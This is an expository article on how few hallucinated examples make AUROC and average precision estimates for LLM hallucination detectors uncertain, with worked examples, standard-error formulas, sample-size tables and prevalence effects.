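# Reporting uncertainty and reliability of hallucination detectors when positive examples are scarce

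## Hallucination detectors, their scores and the two metrics

Large language models sometimes produce fluent text that is false or that their source material doesn't support. Researchers call such text a hallucination and have built many detectors to flag it. A detector gives each output a score. Its developers then use a labeled test set to check how well the scores separate hallucinated outputs from correct ones, and they usually summarize the result as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) or average precision (AP). Papers report both metrics to two or three decimals, but when the test set holds only five or ten hallucinations, a couple of items that happen to score high or low can determine whether a detector looks excellent or useless.

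### What counts as a hallucination

Definitions of hallucination vary. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) separates factual hallucinations, which contradict known facts, from faithfulness hallucinations, which contradict or go beyond a document the user supplied. It adds a third kind for answers that ignore an explicit instruction, such as a length limit. Most tests use a cruder definition. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) count an answer as hallucinated if it doesn't match the reference answer. For short factual questions, a response matches if it contains the reference answer, so "Italian is the official language of Italy" matches "Italian". They checked this rule by hand and found it correct in more than 95% of English cases and more than 88% of cases in other languages.

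Other groups use a second language model to label the answers. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs 16 detectors on 17 datasets, uses GPT-4o-mini to sort each answer into correct, hallucination or abstention, then discards the abstentions. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) uses the same judge but counts a refusal as a hallucination. For a model that often declines to answer, these two conventions could give very different hallucination counts for the same answers.

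The labelling rule can also change the final result substantially. *The Illusion of Progress* tested a simple probability-based detector on Mistral-7B's answers to real Google queries. The detector's AUROC was 0.852 with labels from ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the reference, and 0.584 with labels from the judging model. A confidence interval around either number would not reflect this gap, because the usual intervals account for chance in which items are in the test set and treat the labels as fixed.

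A test item labelled as a hallucination is a positive, and every other labelled item is a negative. An item can be a whole answer, a sentence, a claim or a single token (a word or piece of a word). With m positives and n negatives, the prevalence is m/(m + n). The minority class is the one with fewer items, which on a hard task can be the correct answers.

### Where the scores come from

Li and colleagues sort detectors by how much access to the model they need. Some need only the text, some need the probabilities the model assigned to its words, and some need its internal activations.

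The simplest signal is token probability. Perplexity, for instance, is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the tokens in the answer, so an answer gets a high score when the model assigned its tokens low probabilities.

A second approach is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness, and measure how much the answers disagree. SelfCheckGPT is the best-known example. In one version, a separate model estimates the probability that each extra answer contradicts each sentence of the original answer.

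Semantic entropy uses the same repeated answers but first groups them by meaning, putting two answers together when each implies the other. The score is −Σ p log p, where p is each group's share of the probability. Five equally weighted answers score 0 if they all mean the same thing and log 5, about 1.61, if they all differ in meaning.

A probe is a small classifier that takes as input a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers the model computes internally while it writes. It learns from labelled examples which patterns in those numbers go with hallucination. The probe that Datta and colleagues train has a single hidden layer of 256 units. Because probes need positive examples for both training and testing, a shortage makes them harder to train and harder to evaluate.

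Finally, a judging model can check each claim in the answer against the evidence, and the score is the share of claims the evidence doesn't support. Variants that use less compute have the original model grade its own answer.

These scores are on quite different scales, but AUROC and AP can still be compared across them because both use only the order of the items. Both metrics do depend on the score orientation, which is the choice of whether a high or a low score counts as a sign of hallucination, and this is easy to get wrong. Datta and colleagues give their SelfCheckGPT score as 1 − exp(−L), where L is the average negative log-likelihood of the answer. This score rises as the answer becomes less likely, yet they interpret a high value as a sign of consistency. Reversing the orientation turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A, so such a mistake can make a decent detector look worse than chance.

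### The two metrics, worked by hand

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector when hallucinations are rare. *HaloProbe* (2026), which detects invented objects in image descriptions, notes that a classifier that labels every object as correct gets over 84% accuracy on the paper's data. Ranking metrics avoid this problem because a detector that gives every item the same score does no better than chance.

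AUROC has a neat reading: it is the chance that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative. In a formula,

AUROC = (number of positive–negative pairs in the right order + ½ × number of tied pairs) / (m × n).

The name refers to the area under a curve that plots the share of positives caught against the share of negatives wrongly flagged as the alarm threshold falls. That area equals this fraction. A value of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect.

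Average precision looks only at the places in the ranking where positives turn up. At each of those ranks it takes the precision, meaning the share of items from the top down to that rank that are positive, and then it averages:

AP = (1/m) × Σ (positives found down to rank r) / r, summed over the ranks r of the positives.

Papers often use PR-AUC or AUPRC to mean the area under the precision–recall curve. Average precision (AP) is a common way to compute that area, although other ways of connecting the points on the curve give slightly different values.

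Suppose a detector scores 20 outputs and ranks them from most to least suspicious, with no ties. The outputs at ranks 1, 4 and 12 are hallucinations, and the other 17 are correct.

| Rank of the positive | Negatives scoring below it | Placement value | Precision at that rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 of 17 | 1.00 | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| 4 | 15 of 17 | 0.88 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 12 | 8 of 17 | 0.47 | 3/12 = 0.25 |

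There are 3 × 17 = 51 pairs, and 17 + 15 + 8 = 40 of them are in the right order, so AUROC is 40/51, or 0.78. AUROC is also the mean of the placement values in the third column. A positive's placement value is the share of negatives that score below it. AP is the mean of the last column, (1 + 2/4 + 3/12)/3 = 0.58.

How good an AP of 0.58 is depends on the prevalence, which is 0.15 for this list. A random ordering of a long list gives an AP close to the prevalence. For a list of 20 with three positives, the random average is higher, about 0.27, because a positive ranked near the top by chance contributes a high precision value to the AP.

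If the third hallucination had ranked 5th and the other answers had kept their order, AUROC would rise to 47/51, or 0.92, and AP to 0.70. If it had ranked 20th, they would fall to 0.63 and 0.55. Moving one answer out of twenty changes the metrics this much, even with the same detector, because each positive carries a third of the weight in both.

### Intervals, coverage and the bootstrap

A confidence interval is meant to convey this sort of luck. It comes from a procedure that, if one could draw fresh test sets over and over, would produce a range containing the true value in a stated share of them, usually 95%. The true value is what the detector would score on an unlimited supply of items from the same source. Coverage is the share the procedure really achieves:

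coverage = P(lower limit ≤ true value ≤ upper limit), taken over repeated test sets.

A method's 95% intervals can contain the true value only 80% of the time. Statisticians can't detect this from a single interval, so they check coverage by simulation, where they know the true value.

Most detector papers that report an interval seem to get it from the bootstrap, which treats the test set as a stand-in for the population it was drawn from. *PARALLAX* (2026) is typical. It samples items from the test set with replacement to make a new set of the same size, so some items repeat and others drop out, and computes AUROC on the new set. It does this 1,000 times and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the interval's limits. The probe stays fixed, so the interval doesn't reflect how the detector might vary with different training data.

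With few positives, a bootstrap sample can contain no hallucinations, which leaves AUROC undefined. In the list of 20, the chance of this is 0.85 to the power of 20, or about 4%. A stratified bootstrap avoids the problem by redrawing the positives and negatives separately, so every round has exactly three positives and 17 negatives.

### How one class becomes scarce

Easy tasks are the most natural cause of scarce positive examples. Cherif tested four small models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters on 50 grade-school science questions from the ARC-Challenge set, and only 5 of the 200 answers were labelled as hallucinations. That is surprisingly few for models of this size, and lenient automatic labelling may be part of the reason. Even so, the more capable a model is, the fewer errors it will make on a fixed set of easy questions.

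Benchmark builders can avoid a scarcity of positive examples by setting the class proportions themselves. The widely used *HaluEval* collection is balanced between hallucinated and correct samples, but *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that real-world distributions are skewed. Balanced classes give steadier scores, but those scores are measured on a mix of outputs that may never occur in deployment.

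Finer labels also leave fewer positives. In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) try to find the exact token where a hallucination begins. Only 57 of the 11,914 tokens (0.48%) in their test set of Mistral-7B answers are such starting points. Another 616 tokens continue a hallucination already under way, so counting them too would increase the number of positives more than tenfold. A second test set, from a smaller model, has 265 starting points among 10,985 tokens (2.4%). Tokens from the same answer also tend to resemble each other, so they form a cluster rather than independent items, and the token count overstates the evidence. Gupta and Buscaldi warn about relying on 57 cases.

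Scarce positives also increase the amount of human labelling needed. For *The Illusion of Progress*, three annotators each judged 200 answers, for 600 judgements in total. If 5% of answers were hallucinated, a random sample of 200 would contain about 10 positives. Getting 100 positives would take about 2,000 answers and, with three annotators, 6,000 judgements.

Splitting a test set that looks large can also leave some subsets with no hallucinations. Cherif's 600 answers cover four models and three subject areas, so each combination has 50. Testing six detectors on each of the twelve combinations gives 72 results, but 18 of those have no AUROC because the answers in that combination all belonged to one class. All 18 come from the ARC-Challenge questions, where three of the four models made no labelled errors and the fourth produced all five hallucinations.

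Holding back data for training has the same effect. Li and colleagues test on a fifth of each dataset and don't report class counts in their results, but readers can sometimes work them out from the scores. With classes of size m and n, AUROC moves in steps of 1/(m × n), or half steps where scores tie. All 17 values they print for the model Qwen3-8B on *HumanEval* fit steps of 1/242. *HumanEval* has 164 programming problems, and a fifth of that is about 33. Two class sizes that add up to 33 and multiply to 242 have to be 11 and 22. If that calculation is right, the ranking of detectors on this dataset depends on 11 items of the rarer class.

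On hard tasks, correct answers are the scarce class. *TruthfulQA* consists of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, and 186 of the 200 answers in Cherif's test were hallucinated. That left 14 correct ones, or three to four per model on average. AUROC treats the two classes alike, since swapping the labels and reversing the scores leaves its value unchanged. Five correct answers among 200 are therefore as much of a problem as five hallucinations. The high hallucination rate does provide what Cherif calls "ample positive samples for robust discrimination", but all 186 × 14 = 2,604 pairs that AUROC compares involve the same 14 correct answers. If two of those happen to get unusual scores, a seventh of the pairs are affected.

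High hallucination rates occur in more than one dataset. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) reports that 96% of the training examples in *PsiloQA*, a question-answering collection, contain a hallucination. In *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about medical images, the hallucination rate ranges from 44.1% for one model to 76.5% for another on the same task. Unlike AUROC, AP depends on which class is treated as positive. With 186 positives out of 200, a random ordering gets an AP of about 0.93, which a reader who doesn't know the prevalence could mistake for excellent performance.

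## What theory says about AUROC with few positives

A detector's AUROC on one test set differs from its true AUROC by chance. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference. It is the standard deviation of the AUROC over repeated test sets with the same numbers of positives and negatives. Roughly 95% of test sets give an AUROC within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. When positives are scarce, almost all of the standard error comes from them, so adding negatives barely reduces it.

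### Two sources of luck

With m positives and n negatives, AUROC is the mean of the positives' placement values V, the shares of negatives that score below them:

AUROC = (V₁ + V₂ + … + Vₘ) / m.

This agrees with the pair-counting definition, because n × V is the number of pairs in which that positive outscores a negative.

If the test set had unlimited negatives, every placement value would be exact. The m values would then be independent draws from a population with mean equal to the true AUROC and variance σ₊², so their average would have variance σ₊²/m.

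A real test set has a limited number of negatives, and every placement value uses the same ones. If a few correct answers happen to get unusually high scores, all the placement values fall together. More positives don't reduce this error, but more negatives do. It adds roughly σ₋²/n, where σ₋² is the variance, across the negatives, of the share of positives that score above each one. So

variance of AUROC ≈ σ₊²/m + σ₋²/n,

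and the standard error is the square root.

The common way to estimate this from data, which DeLong and colleagues published in 1988, is to replace σ₊² and σ₋² with the observed variances (Cho, Matthews and Harel, 2018, *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*). *Sampling variability of nonparametric estimates of the areas under receiver operating characteristic* (1997) examines the algebraic links between this "placements" method and the jackknife, which recomputes the AUROC leaving out one item at a time.

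In the list of 20 outputs with hallucinations at ranks 1, 4 and 12, the hallucinations have placement values of 1.00, 0.88 and 0.47. The variance of these values is 0.077, and dividing by 3 gives 0.026. Among the 17 negatives, two have one hallucination ranked above them, seven have two and eight have all three. The share of hallucinations ranked above each negative has a variance of 0.055, and dividing by 17 gives 0.003. Adding the two results gives an estimated variance of 0.029 for the AUROC of 0.78, or a standard error of 0.17. The three hallucinations account for 89% of that variance, although they are only 15% of the items.

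### The Hanley–McNeil formula

DeLong's method needs a finished test set. A researcher who is deciding how many outputs to label needs the standard error in advance. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave radiologists a formula that works for this:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q1 − A²) + (n − 1)(Q2 − A²)] / (m × n).

Here SE is the standard error, A is the true AUROC, and m and n are the numbers of positives and negatives. Q1 is the probability that two randomly chosen positives both score higher than one randomly chosen negative. Q2 is the probability that one randomly chosen positive scores higher than two randomly chosen negatives.

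Q2 − A² equals σ₊². A positive that outscores a share p of all negatives outscores two random negatives with probability p². Q2 is the average of p² over the positives and A is the average of p, so Q2 − A² is the variance of p. Similarly, Q1 − A² equals σ₋².

Q1 and Q2 depend on how the scores in each class are distributed, which nobody knows before the test. Hanley and McNeil assume that both classes have exponentially distributed scores, meaning that most scores are low and a long tail stretches upwards, with a higher average for the positives. That gives

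Q1 = A / (2 − A) and Q2 = 2A² / (1 + A).

The assumption is a little less restrictive than it looks. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it's enough that a single order-preserving rescaling would make the scores in both classes exponentially distributed.

For a true AUROC of 0.8, Q1 is 0.667, Q2 is 0.711 and A² is 0.64. With 5 positives and 195 negatives, the numerator is 0.16 + 4 × 0.0267 + 194 × 0.0711 = 14.06. Dividing by 975 gives 0.0144, and the square root is 0.120. The same calculation for other test sets gives the following.

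| Positives | Negatives | Total items | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 | 50 | 0.123 |
| 5 | 195 | 200 | 0.120 |
| 5 | 1,995 | 2,000 | 0.119 |
| 10 | 190 | 200 | 0.085 |
| 50 | 150 | 200 | 0.040 |
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 0.031 |

Total test set size is therefore a poor guide to how precise an AUROC estimate is. Increasing the test set from 50 to 2,000 items while keeping five positives lowers the standard error by 0.004, and unlimited negatives would still leave it at 0.119. Among the four test sets of 200 items, the standard error varies almost fourfold.

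The number of pairs is just as misleading, because with five positives and 195 negatives, each positive appears in 195 of the 975 pairs. Hanley and McNeil compare their standard errors with those from independent pairs, where no item appears twice. By that comparison, the 975 pairs estimate AUROC about as precisely as 11 independent pairs would.

Banks also have few positives when they test credit scores, because few borrowers default. Tasche (2009), in *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves*, notes that a typical corporate loan portfolio has at most 1,000 borrowers and may have fewer than 20 defaults in a year. With 20 defaults among 1,000 borrowers and a true AUROC of 0.8, the formula gives a standard error of 0.060, which is larger than the 0.040 for 200 items with 50 positives.

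Dividing by m × n in the formula is right when A, Q1 and Q2 are the true values. Cho and colleagues point out that if researchers use estimates from the same test set instead, the estimated variance is too small on average, so they divide by (m − 1)(n − 1). This raises the standard error from 0.120 to 0.135 for 5 positives and 195 negatives, but makes little difference for 50 positives and 150 negatives. The correction can't help when every positive outscores every negative, because the estimated AUROC is then 1 and the estimated standard error is zero, even with two positives.

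The original formula also ignores ties, which some hallucination detectors produce often. For example, semantic entropy computed from five equally weighted answers can take only seven values. Cho and colleagues handle ties by subtracting a quarter of the probability of a tie from the A(1 − A) term.

### How many positives a test needs

With many negatives, only the positives' part of the variance matters. Under the exponential assumption Q2 − A² simplifies to A²(1 − A)/(1 + A). If w is the half-width of the 95% interval, meaning the distance from the estimate to either limit, then setting w equal to 1.96 standard errors gives

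m ≈ (1.96 / w)² × A²(1 − A) / (1 + A).

For a true AUROC of 0.8, a confidence interval with a half-width of 0.10 requires about 27 positives, and a half-width of 0.05 requires about 109, because halving the interval takes four times as many positives. If 5% of outputs are hallucinations, that means labelling about 540 outputs for the wider interval and 2,180 for the narrower one. If the test set had only as many negatives as positives, the wider interval would require about 38 positives instead of 27.

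The answer also depends on the true AUROC:

| True AUROC | Positives for ±0.10 | Positives for ±0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 128 |
| 0.6 | 35 | 138 |
| 0.7 | 33 | 133 |
| 0.8 | 27 | 109 |
| 0.9 | 16 | 66 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 36 |

The number of positives needed is largest at a true AUROC of about 0.62 and falls quickly above 0.8, because a strong detector ranks nearly all positives near the top and their placement values vary little. Since the true AUROC is unknown before the test, a cautious plan would use the largest requirement, about 35 positives for ±0.10 and 139 for ±0.05.

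I would not trust the small numbers at the bottom of the table, because symmetric intervals don't make sense there. For example, an interval with a half-width of 0.10 around an AUROC of 0.95 extends past 1. Hanley and McNeil found in simulations that estimates are skewed towards 0.5, and that the skew gets worse as the true value approaches 1. Their rule of thumb is to avoid symmetric intervals when the expected number of wrongly ordered pairs, counted in equivalent independent pairs, is below 5. That number is about 1 for nine positives and a true AUROC of 0.95, and about 2 for the earlier case of 5 positives, 195 negatives and an AUROC of 0.8.

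The number of positives matters for other metrics too. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) gives sample sizes for recall, the share of positives that a classifier catches. If the true recall is 0.9, a 90% interval with a half-width of 0.05 requires 99 positives, or 396 labelled texts when a quarter of the texts are positive.

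Showing that one detector beats another usually takes more positives. Hanley and McNeil calculate that to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true AUROCs of 0.825 and 0.90, using a one-sided test at the 5% level, each detector needs 176 positives and 176 negatives. Even with unlimited negatives, their formula still requires about 135 positives per detector.

Those figures assume that each detector gets its own test items. Hallucination researchers usually run all their detectors on the same outputs, which helps because an unusually hard set of items affects them all. *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* (Emir, Can and colleagues, 2026) found that, for continuous scores, raising the correlation between two tests from 0.3 to 0.8 cut the required sample by 68%. Even so, detecting a difference of 0.02 from a baseline of 0.80 took at least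 909 cases in each class. Many published differences between hallucination detectors are about 0.02.

### How much the assumed distribution matters

Hanley and McNeil defend the exponential assumption by trying other distributions. They report that the standard error depends almost entirely on A and very little on the shape of the distributions, and that the exponential assumption gives slightly conservative estimates. For one reader's ratings of 109 brain scans on a five-point scale, it gave a standard error of 0.031, compared with 0.030 from a more elaborate statistical fit.

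But that example had 51 abnormal scans and 58 normal ones. In a balanced test set, Q1 and Q2 have almost equal weight, and changes in the distributions that raise one tend to lower the other. With five positives and 195 negatives, Q2 has nearly all the weight, so a change in Q1 does little to offset a change in Q2.

For comparison, when the scores in each class are normally distributed, Tasche gives the AUROC as Φ(d / √(s₊² + s₋²)), where d is the distance between the two class averages, s₊ and s₋ are the standard deviations of the scores in each class, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Many combinations of d, s₊ and s₋ produce an AUROC of 0.8. The table below shows Q1 and Q2, computed numerically, for three of them. It also includes an extreme case in which four out of five hallucinations score above every correct answer and the rest score below them all.

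| Scores with a true AUROC of 0.8 | Standard error, 5 positives and 195 negatives | Positives for ±0.10, many negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, positives half as spread out | 0.062 | 6 |
| Normal, equal spread | 0.099 | 18 |
| Exponential | 0.120 | 27 |
| Normal, positives twice as spread out | 0.134 | 34 |
| All or nothing | 0.179 | 61 |

The last row is the worst case for any distribution, because a placement value lies between 0 and 1 and its variance therefore can't exceed A(1 − A), which here is 0.16. Something close to this case seems possible for hallucinations. A detector based on token probability could catch the errors a model generates with low probability but give those generated with high probability some of the lowest scores in the test set. Planning for 27 positives is therefore a reasonable starting point, but a few badly missed hallucinations in a pilot sample are a reason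 to plan for more.

The exponential assumption also treats the two classes differently. The formula gives a standard error of 0.076 with 195 positives and five negatives, but 0.120 with five positives and 195 negatives. AUROC treats the classes alike, so the difference comes entirely from the assumed distributions. Normal scores with equal spread give 0.099 in both cases. For a hard task such as the *TruthfulQA* test, where only 14 of Cherif's 200 answers were correct, it's safer to treat the 14 correct answers as the positives in the formula. At a true AUROC of 0.8, this gives a standard error of 0.072 instead of the 0.048 from the usual labelling.

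### Clustered items count for less

All these calculations treat the test items as independent. But one answer can contain several false claims, and one false claim can span many tokens. If a model confidently invents a scientist, a detector that relies on token probability may miss the invented birthplace, university and prize as well. These claims will have similar placement values, so labelling all of them reveals little more about the detector than labelling one.

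Survey statisticians describe this with the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies a variance. Anglin uses it for texts written by the same person. With B items in each cluster it is approximately

design effect = 1 + ρ(B − 1),

where ρ, the intra-class correlation, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between clusters. Anglin applies this to proportions such as precision and recall. The positives' part of the AUROC variance is also the variance of an average, so the same factor works there if ρ describes the placement values of the positives. Dividing m by the design effect gives the effective number of positives.

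Suppose a test set has 30 hallucinated claims, five from each of six answers, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so the 30 claims are equivalent to 10 independent ones. With a true AUROC of 0.8 and many negatives, the standard error rises from 0.049 to 0.084. If ρ were 1, the claims would count as only six, one per answer.

Having few clusters also makes it hard to estimate precisely how much the clusters differ. Anglin allows for this by using the wider t distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of clusters minus one. For six answers, this reduces the effective number from 10 to about 6. Ignoring even mild clustering can lower coverage. In Anglin's simulations of a proportion, with about three texts per person and ρ near 0.1, bootstrap intervals that treated the texts as independent covered the true value about 92% of the time on average, instead of 95%.

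Token-level tests can have much larger clusters. If every hallucinated token counts as a positive, Gupta and Buscaldi's Mistral-7B test set has 673 positives in 57 runs, or about 12 per run. If ρ were 0.9 within a run, the 673 tokens would be equivalent to about 63 independent positives, hardly more than the number of runs. If several runs came from the same answer, the effective number of positives would be lower still.

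Negatives form clusters too, but this matters less when there are plenty of them. *Nonparametric ROC Summary Statistics for Correlated Diagnostic Marker Data* (2012) treats a related medical problem, in which each patient can have several abnormal or normal locations. The variance still splits into one part for each class. Hallucination data are messier because true and false claims often come from the same answer. If a detector gives every claim in that answer a high score, the scores of positives and negatives become correlated, and the design effect for the positives alone doesn't account for that correlation.

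Researchers can still use it as an approximation when planning a study. With five hallucinated claims per answer and a ρ of 0.5, they would need 81 hallucinated claims from about 16 answers to match 27 independent positives. With one claim per answer, they would need only 27 hallucinated claims, but these would have to come from 27 different answers.

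## What theory says about average precision with few positives

AUROC weights every positive-negative pair equally, whereas average precision gives far more weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking. With few positives, average precision can therefore depend almost entirely on the ranks of one or two of them. Unlike AUROC, it also depends on prevalence.

### The top of the ranking counts most

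The list of 20 outputs with hallucinations at ranks 1, 4 and 12 has an AUROC of 0.78 and an AP of 0.58. Suppose the hallucination at rank 1 swaps places with the correct answer just below it. That puts one more of the 51 pairs in the wrong order, so AUROC falls to 39/51, or 0.76. But the precision at that hallucination drops from 1 to 1/2, and AP falls to (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/12)/3 = 0.42. Moving the hallucination at rank 12 down one place instead would lower AUROC by the same amount but AP by only 0.006.

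In general, when a positive at rank r swaps with a negative just below it,

loss in AP = k / (m × r × (r + 1)) and loss in AUROC = 1 / (m × n),

where k is the number of positives down to rank r. With five positives and 195 negatives, a swap at the very top costs 0.10 in AP and 0.001 in AUROC. Adding more negatives makes the AUROC loss even smaller but leaves the AP loss at 0.10.

Su, Yuan and Zhu (2013), in *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction*, describe this difference with a simple model. A share β of the items in the top part of the ranking are positive, and the remaining positives lie evenly through the rest. If π is the prevalence, then approximately

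(AP − π) / (1 − π) ≈ β × (2 × AUROC − 1).

Both sides put a random ranking at 0, and the factor β rewards a detector whose first flags are mostly right.

For example, suppose 5% of outputs are hallucinations. A narrow detector puts half of them in the top 5% of its ranking, where one item in two is a hallucination, and orders the rest at random. A broad detector puts 90% of the hallucinations in the top 45%, where one item in ten is a hallucination. Both have an AUROC of 0.74, but the narrow detector's AP is 0.30 and the broad detector's is 0.10.

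### What a random ranking scores

Researchers usually take the prevalence as the AP of a random ranking, but the true average is higher on short lists. *Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation* (Bestgen, 2015) shows this by listing all ten possible rankings of five documents, two of them relevant. AP averages 0.593 over these rankings, although the prevalence is 0.40.

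The excess arises because each positive counts towards its own precision. At rank r, a positive counts itself plus, on average, (r − 1)(m − 1)/(N − 1) others above it, where N is the total number of items. Averaging over all ranks gives

expected AP = m/N + (N − m)(H − 1) / (N(N − 1)), with H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N.

This reproduces Bestgen's 0.593. Resta (2012) had already obtained a closed-form expression for the same quantity in *On the Expected Average Precision of the Random Ranker*.

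| Positives | Total items | Prevalence | Expected AP of a random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.150 | 0.266 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.100 | 0.164 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.025 | 0.049 |
| 5 | 600 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| 50 | 200 | 0.250 | 0.268 |

Bestgen considers the prevalence an excellent approximation of the average precision expected from random ranking when there are at least 600 items, because the two then differ by less than 0.01. With five positives in 600 items, though, the prevalence is only about 0.008, so a difference of 0.01 would mean that a worthless detector scores about twice the baseline.

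A single random ranking can also score well above the average for random rankings. With five positives among 200 items, there is a 5% chance that at least one lands in the top two places, which is enough to give an AP of at least 0.10, four times the prevalence. *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings* (2025) and *On the Null Distribution of the Precision and Recall Curve* derive the mean and variance of a random ranking's score, so researchers can check how far a result lies outside the range expected by chance.

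### Scores at different prevalences don't compare

Suppose a detector, at some threshold, flags a share TPR of the hallucinations and a share FPR of the correct answers. Neither share depends on how common hallucinations are, but precision does:

precision = TPR × π / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π)).

*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a classifier with a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.001. Its precision falls from 98.5% to 37.5% when prevalence falls from 10% to 0.1%.

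AP also depends on prevalence. In a simulation in *Reporting accuracy of rare event classifiers*, AUROC stayed near 0.76 at every prevalence, while the area under the precision–recall curve fell from 0.753 at 50% prevalence to 0.118 at 2.5%. The two areas still differ, at 0.51 and 0.10, after each is rescaled so that a value equal to the prevalence becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1.

Brabec and colleagues show that prevalence can even change which of two detectors has the higher AP. It can also greatly widen a small gap in AP. Su and colleagues compared two blood markers for prostate cancer whose AUROCs were nearly identical and whose APs were 0.856 and 0.802. When they inflated the number of healthy subjects a hundredfold by copying them, the APs fell to 0.571 and 0.062. The exact figures deserve some caution because one marker's AUROC also fell, from 0.849 to 0.783, and copying subjects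 shouldn't change AUROC.

Two hallucination studies from 2026 show the problem at opposite ends of the prevalence range. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* tests RadFlag, a detector that measures agreement between repeated answers. On answers from the medical model MedGemma-4B, RadFlag has an area under the precision–recall curve of 73.05%. A random ranking would do better, because 76.5% of the answers are hallucinations, and RadFlag's AUROC is only 37.03%. At this prevalence, even the worst possible ranking, with every correct answer above every hallucination, would have an AP of about 56%.

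Comparing precision–recall areas across models is just as misleading. MaxProb, another detector in the benchmark, scores an answer by its least probable token. Its precision–recall area is higher on MedGemma-4B than on the larger MedGemma-27B (85.59% against 81.99%), but its AUROC is much lower (59.20% against 80.93%). The hallucination rate is also higher on MedGemma-4B (76.5% against 61.1%). Because precision–recall area is sensitive to this rate, the benchmark uses AUROC as its main metric and compares precision–recall areas only between detectors tested on the same model.

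At the other end, only 2.4% of the tokens in Gupta and Buscaldi's primary test set begin a hallucination. Their main detector has an AUROC of 0.895 and an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.362. When it assigns labels, it finds 23% of the starting points with a precision of 54%. That is about 61 of 265, with about 52 false alarms, which few readers would guess from an AUROC of almost 0.9.

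Gupta and Buscaldi point out that 0.362 is 15 times the random baseline of 0.024. Such ratios are also hard to compare across test sets. On their Mistral-7B test set, where only 0.48% of tokens are starting points, the best result in their main comparison is 0.242, about 50 times the prevalence. No detector could reach a ratio of 50 on the primary test set, because a perfect score of 1 is only 41 times the prevalence there.

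As a remedy, Brabec and colleagues propose estimating TPR and FPR from the test set and then calculating precision for whatever prevalence matters. Applied to the list of 20, this changes the AP from 0.58 to 0.83 at a prevalence of 50% and 0.38 at 2%. The last figure is unreliable. The hallucination at rank 1 contributes 0.33 of the 0.38, because no correct answer ranks above it and the estimated precision there is 1 at any prevalence. But with only 17 correct answers in the list, the true FPR at that threshold could easily be 5%, which would reduce the precision there to 0.12 at a prevalence of 2%.

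### One curve, several areas

Average precision (AP) is a sum with one term for each increase in recall (the share of positives found so far). Each term is the precision at that point multiplied by the increase. Many programs instead join the points of the precision–recall curve with straight lines and measure the area underneath with trapezoids. Papers don't always distinguish the two. For instance, *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* reports a trapezoidal area as average precision.

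With few positives, the points are far apart, so the choice matters. Boyd, Eng and Page (2013), in *Area under the Precision-Recall Curve*, compare several versions. Their lower trapezoid starts each line from the lowest precision at a given recall, and the upper trapezoid from the highest. If the curve begins at a precision of 1, the list of 20 has a lower trapezoid area of 0.54 and an upper trapezoid area of 0.71, compared with an AP of 0.58.

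Connecting the points of the curve with straight lines also gives the first item in the ranking more weight. Swapping the hallucination at rank 1 with the correct answer below it changes the precision at the start of the curve from 1 to 0. This lowers the lower trapezoid area by 0.25, from 0.54 to 0.29, while AP falls by 0.17.

Tied scores can cause much larger errors. Suppose a detector gives all 200 outputs the same score and five of them are hallucinations. The only real point on its curve has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.025. Some software adds an artificial starting point with a recall of 0 and a precision of 1, and the area under a straight line between the two points is 0.51. The AP is 0.025, as it should be for a detector whose scores don't separate hallucinations from other outputs. *Precision–Recall Curves*, a page in the documentation of the statistics program MedCalc, warns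 that linear interpolation substantially overestimates the area, and the program uses a curved interpolation instead.

In simulations with 10% prevalence and only 10 positives, Boyd and colleagues found that none of eight estimators was clearly best and that most overestimated the true area under the precision-recall curve. They recommend average precision, the lower trapezoid, or the curved interpolation that uses the median precision at each recall. The printed formula for that interpolation has its two constants swapped, so anyone programming it should redo the integral.

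### Which metric suits rare positives

Many researchers believe that precision–recall curves are a better choice than ROC curves whenever positives are rare, an argument closely associated with Saito and Rehmsmeier. As Brabec and colleagues present it, precision–recall curves can reveal poor performance that an ROC curve hides. With five hallucinations among 2,000 outputs, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of the correct answers looks almost perfect on an ROC curve, yet it raises about 20 false alarms and catches at most five hallucinations. Brabec and colleagues add that AUROC can depend heavily on thresholds that produce too many false alarms for practical use.

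Su and colleagues make a similar argument from medical screening. When a disease is rare, doctors want to raise few alarms and have as many of them as possible be correct, so a metric that emphasizes the top of the ranking suits them.

*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024), by McDermott and co-authors, challenges the general rule that the area under the precision–recall curve is better for imbalanced classes. Their literature search found 424 papers that make or cite some version of this claim.

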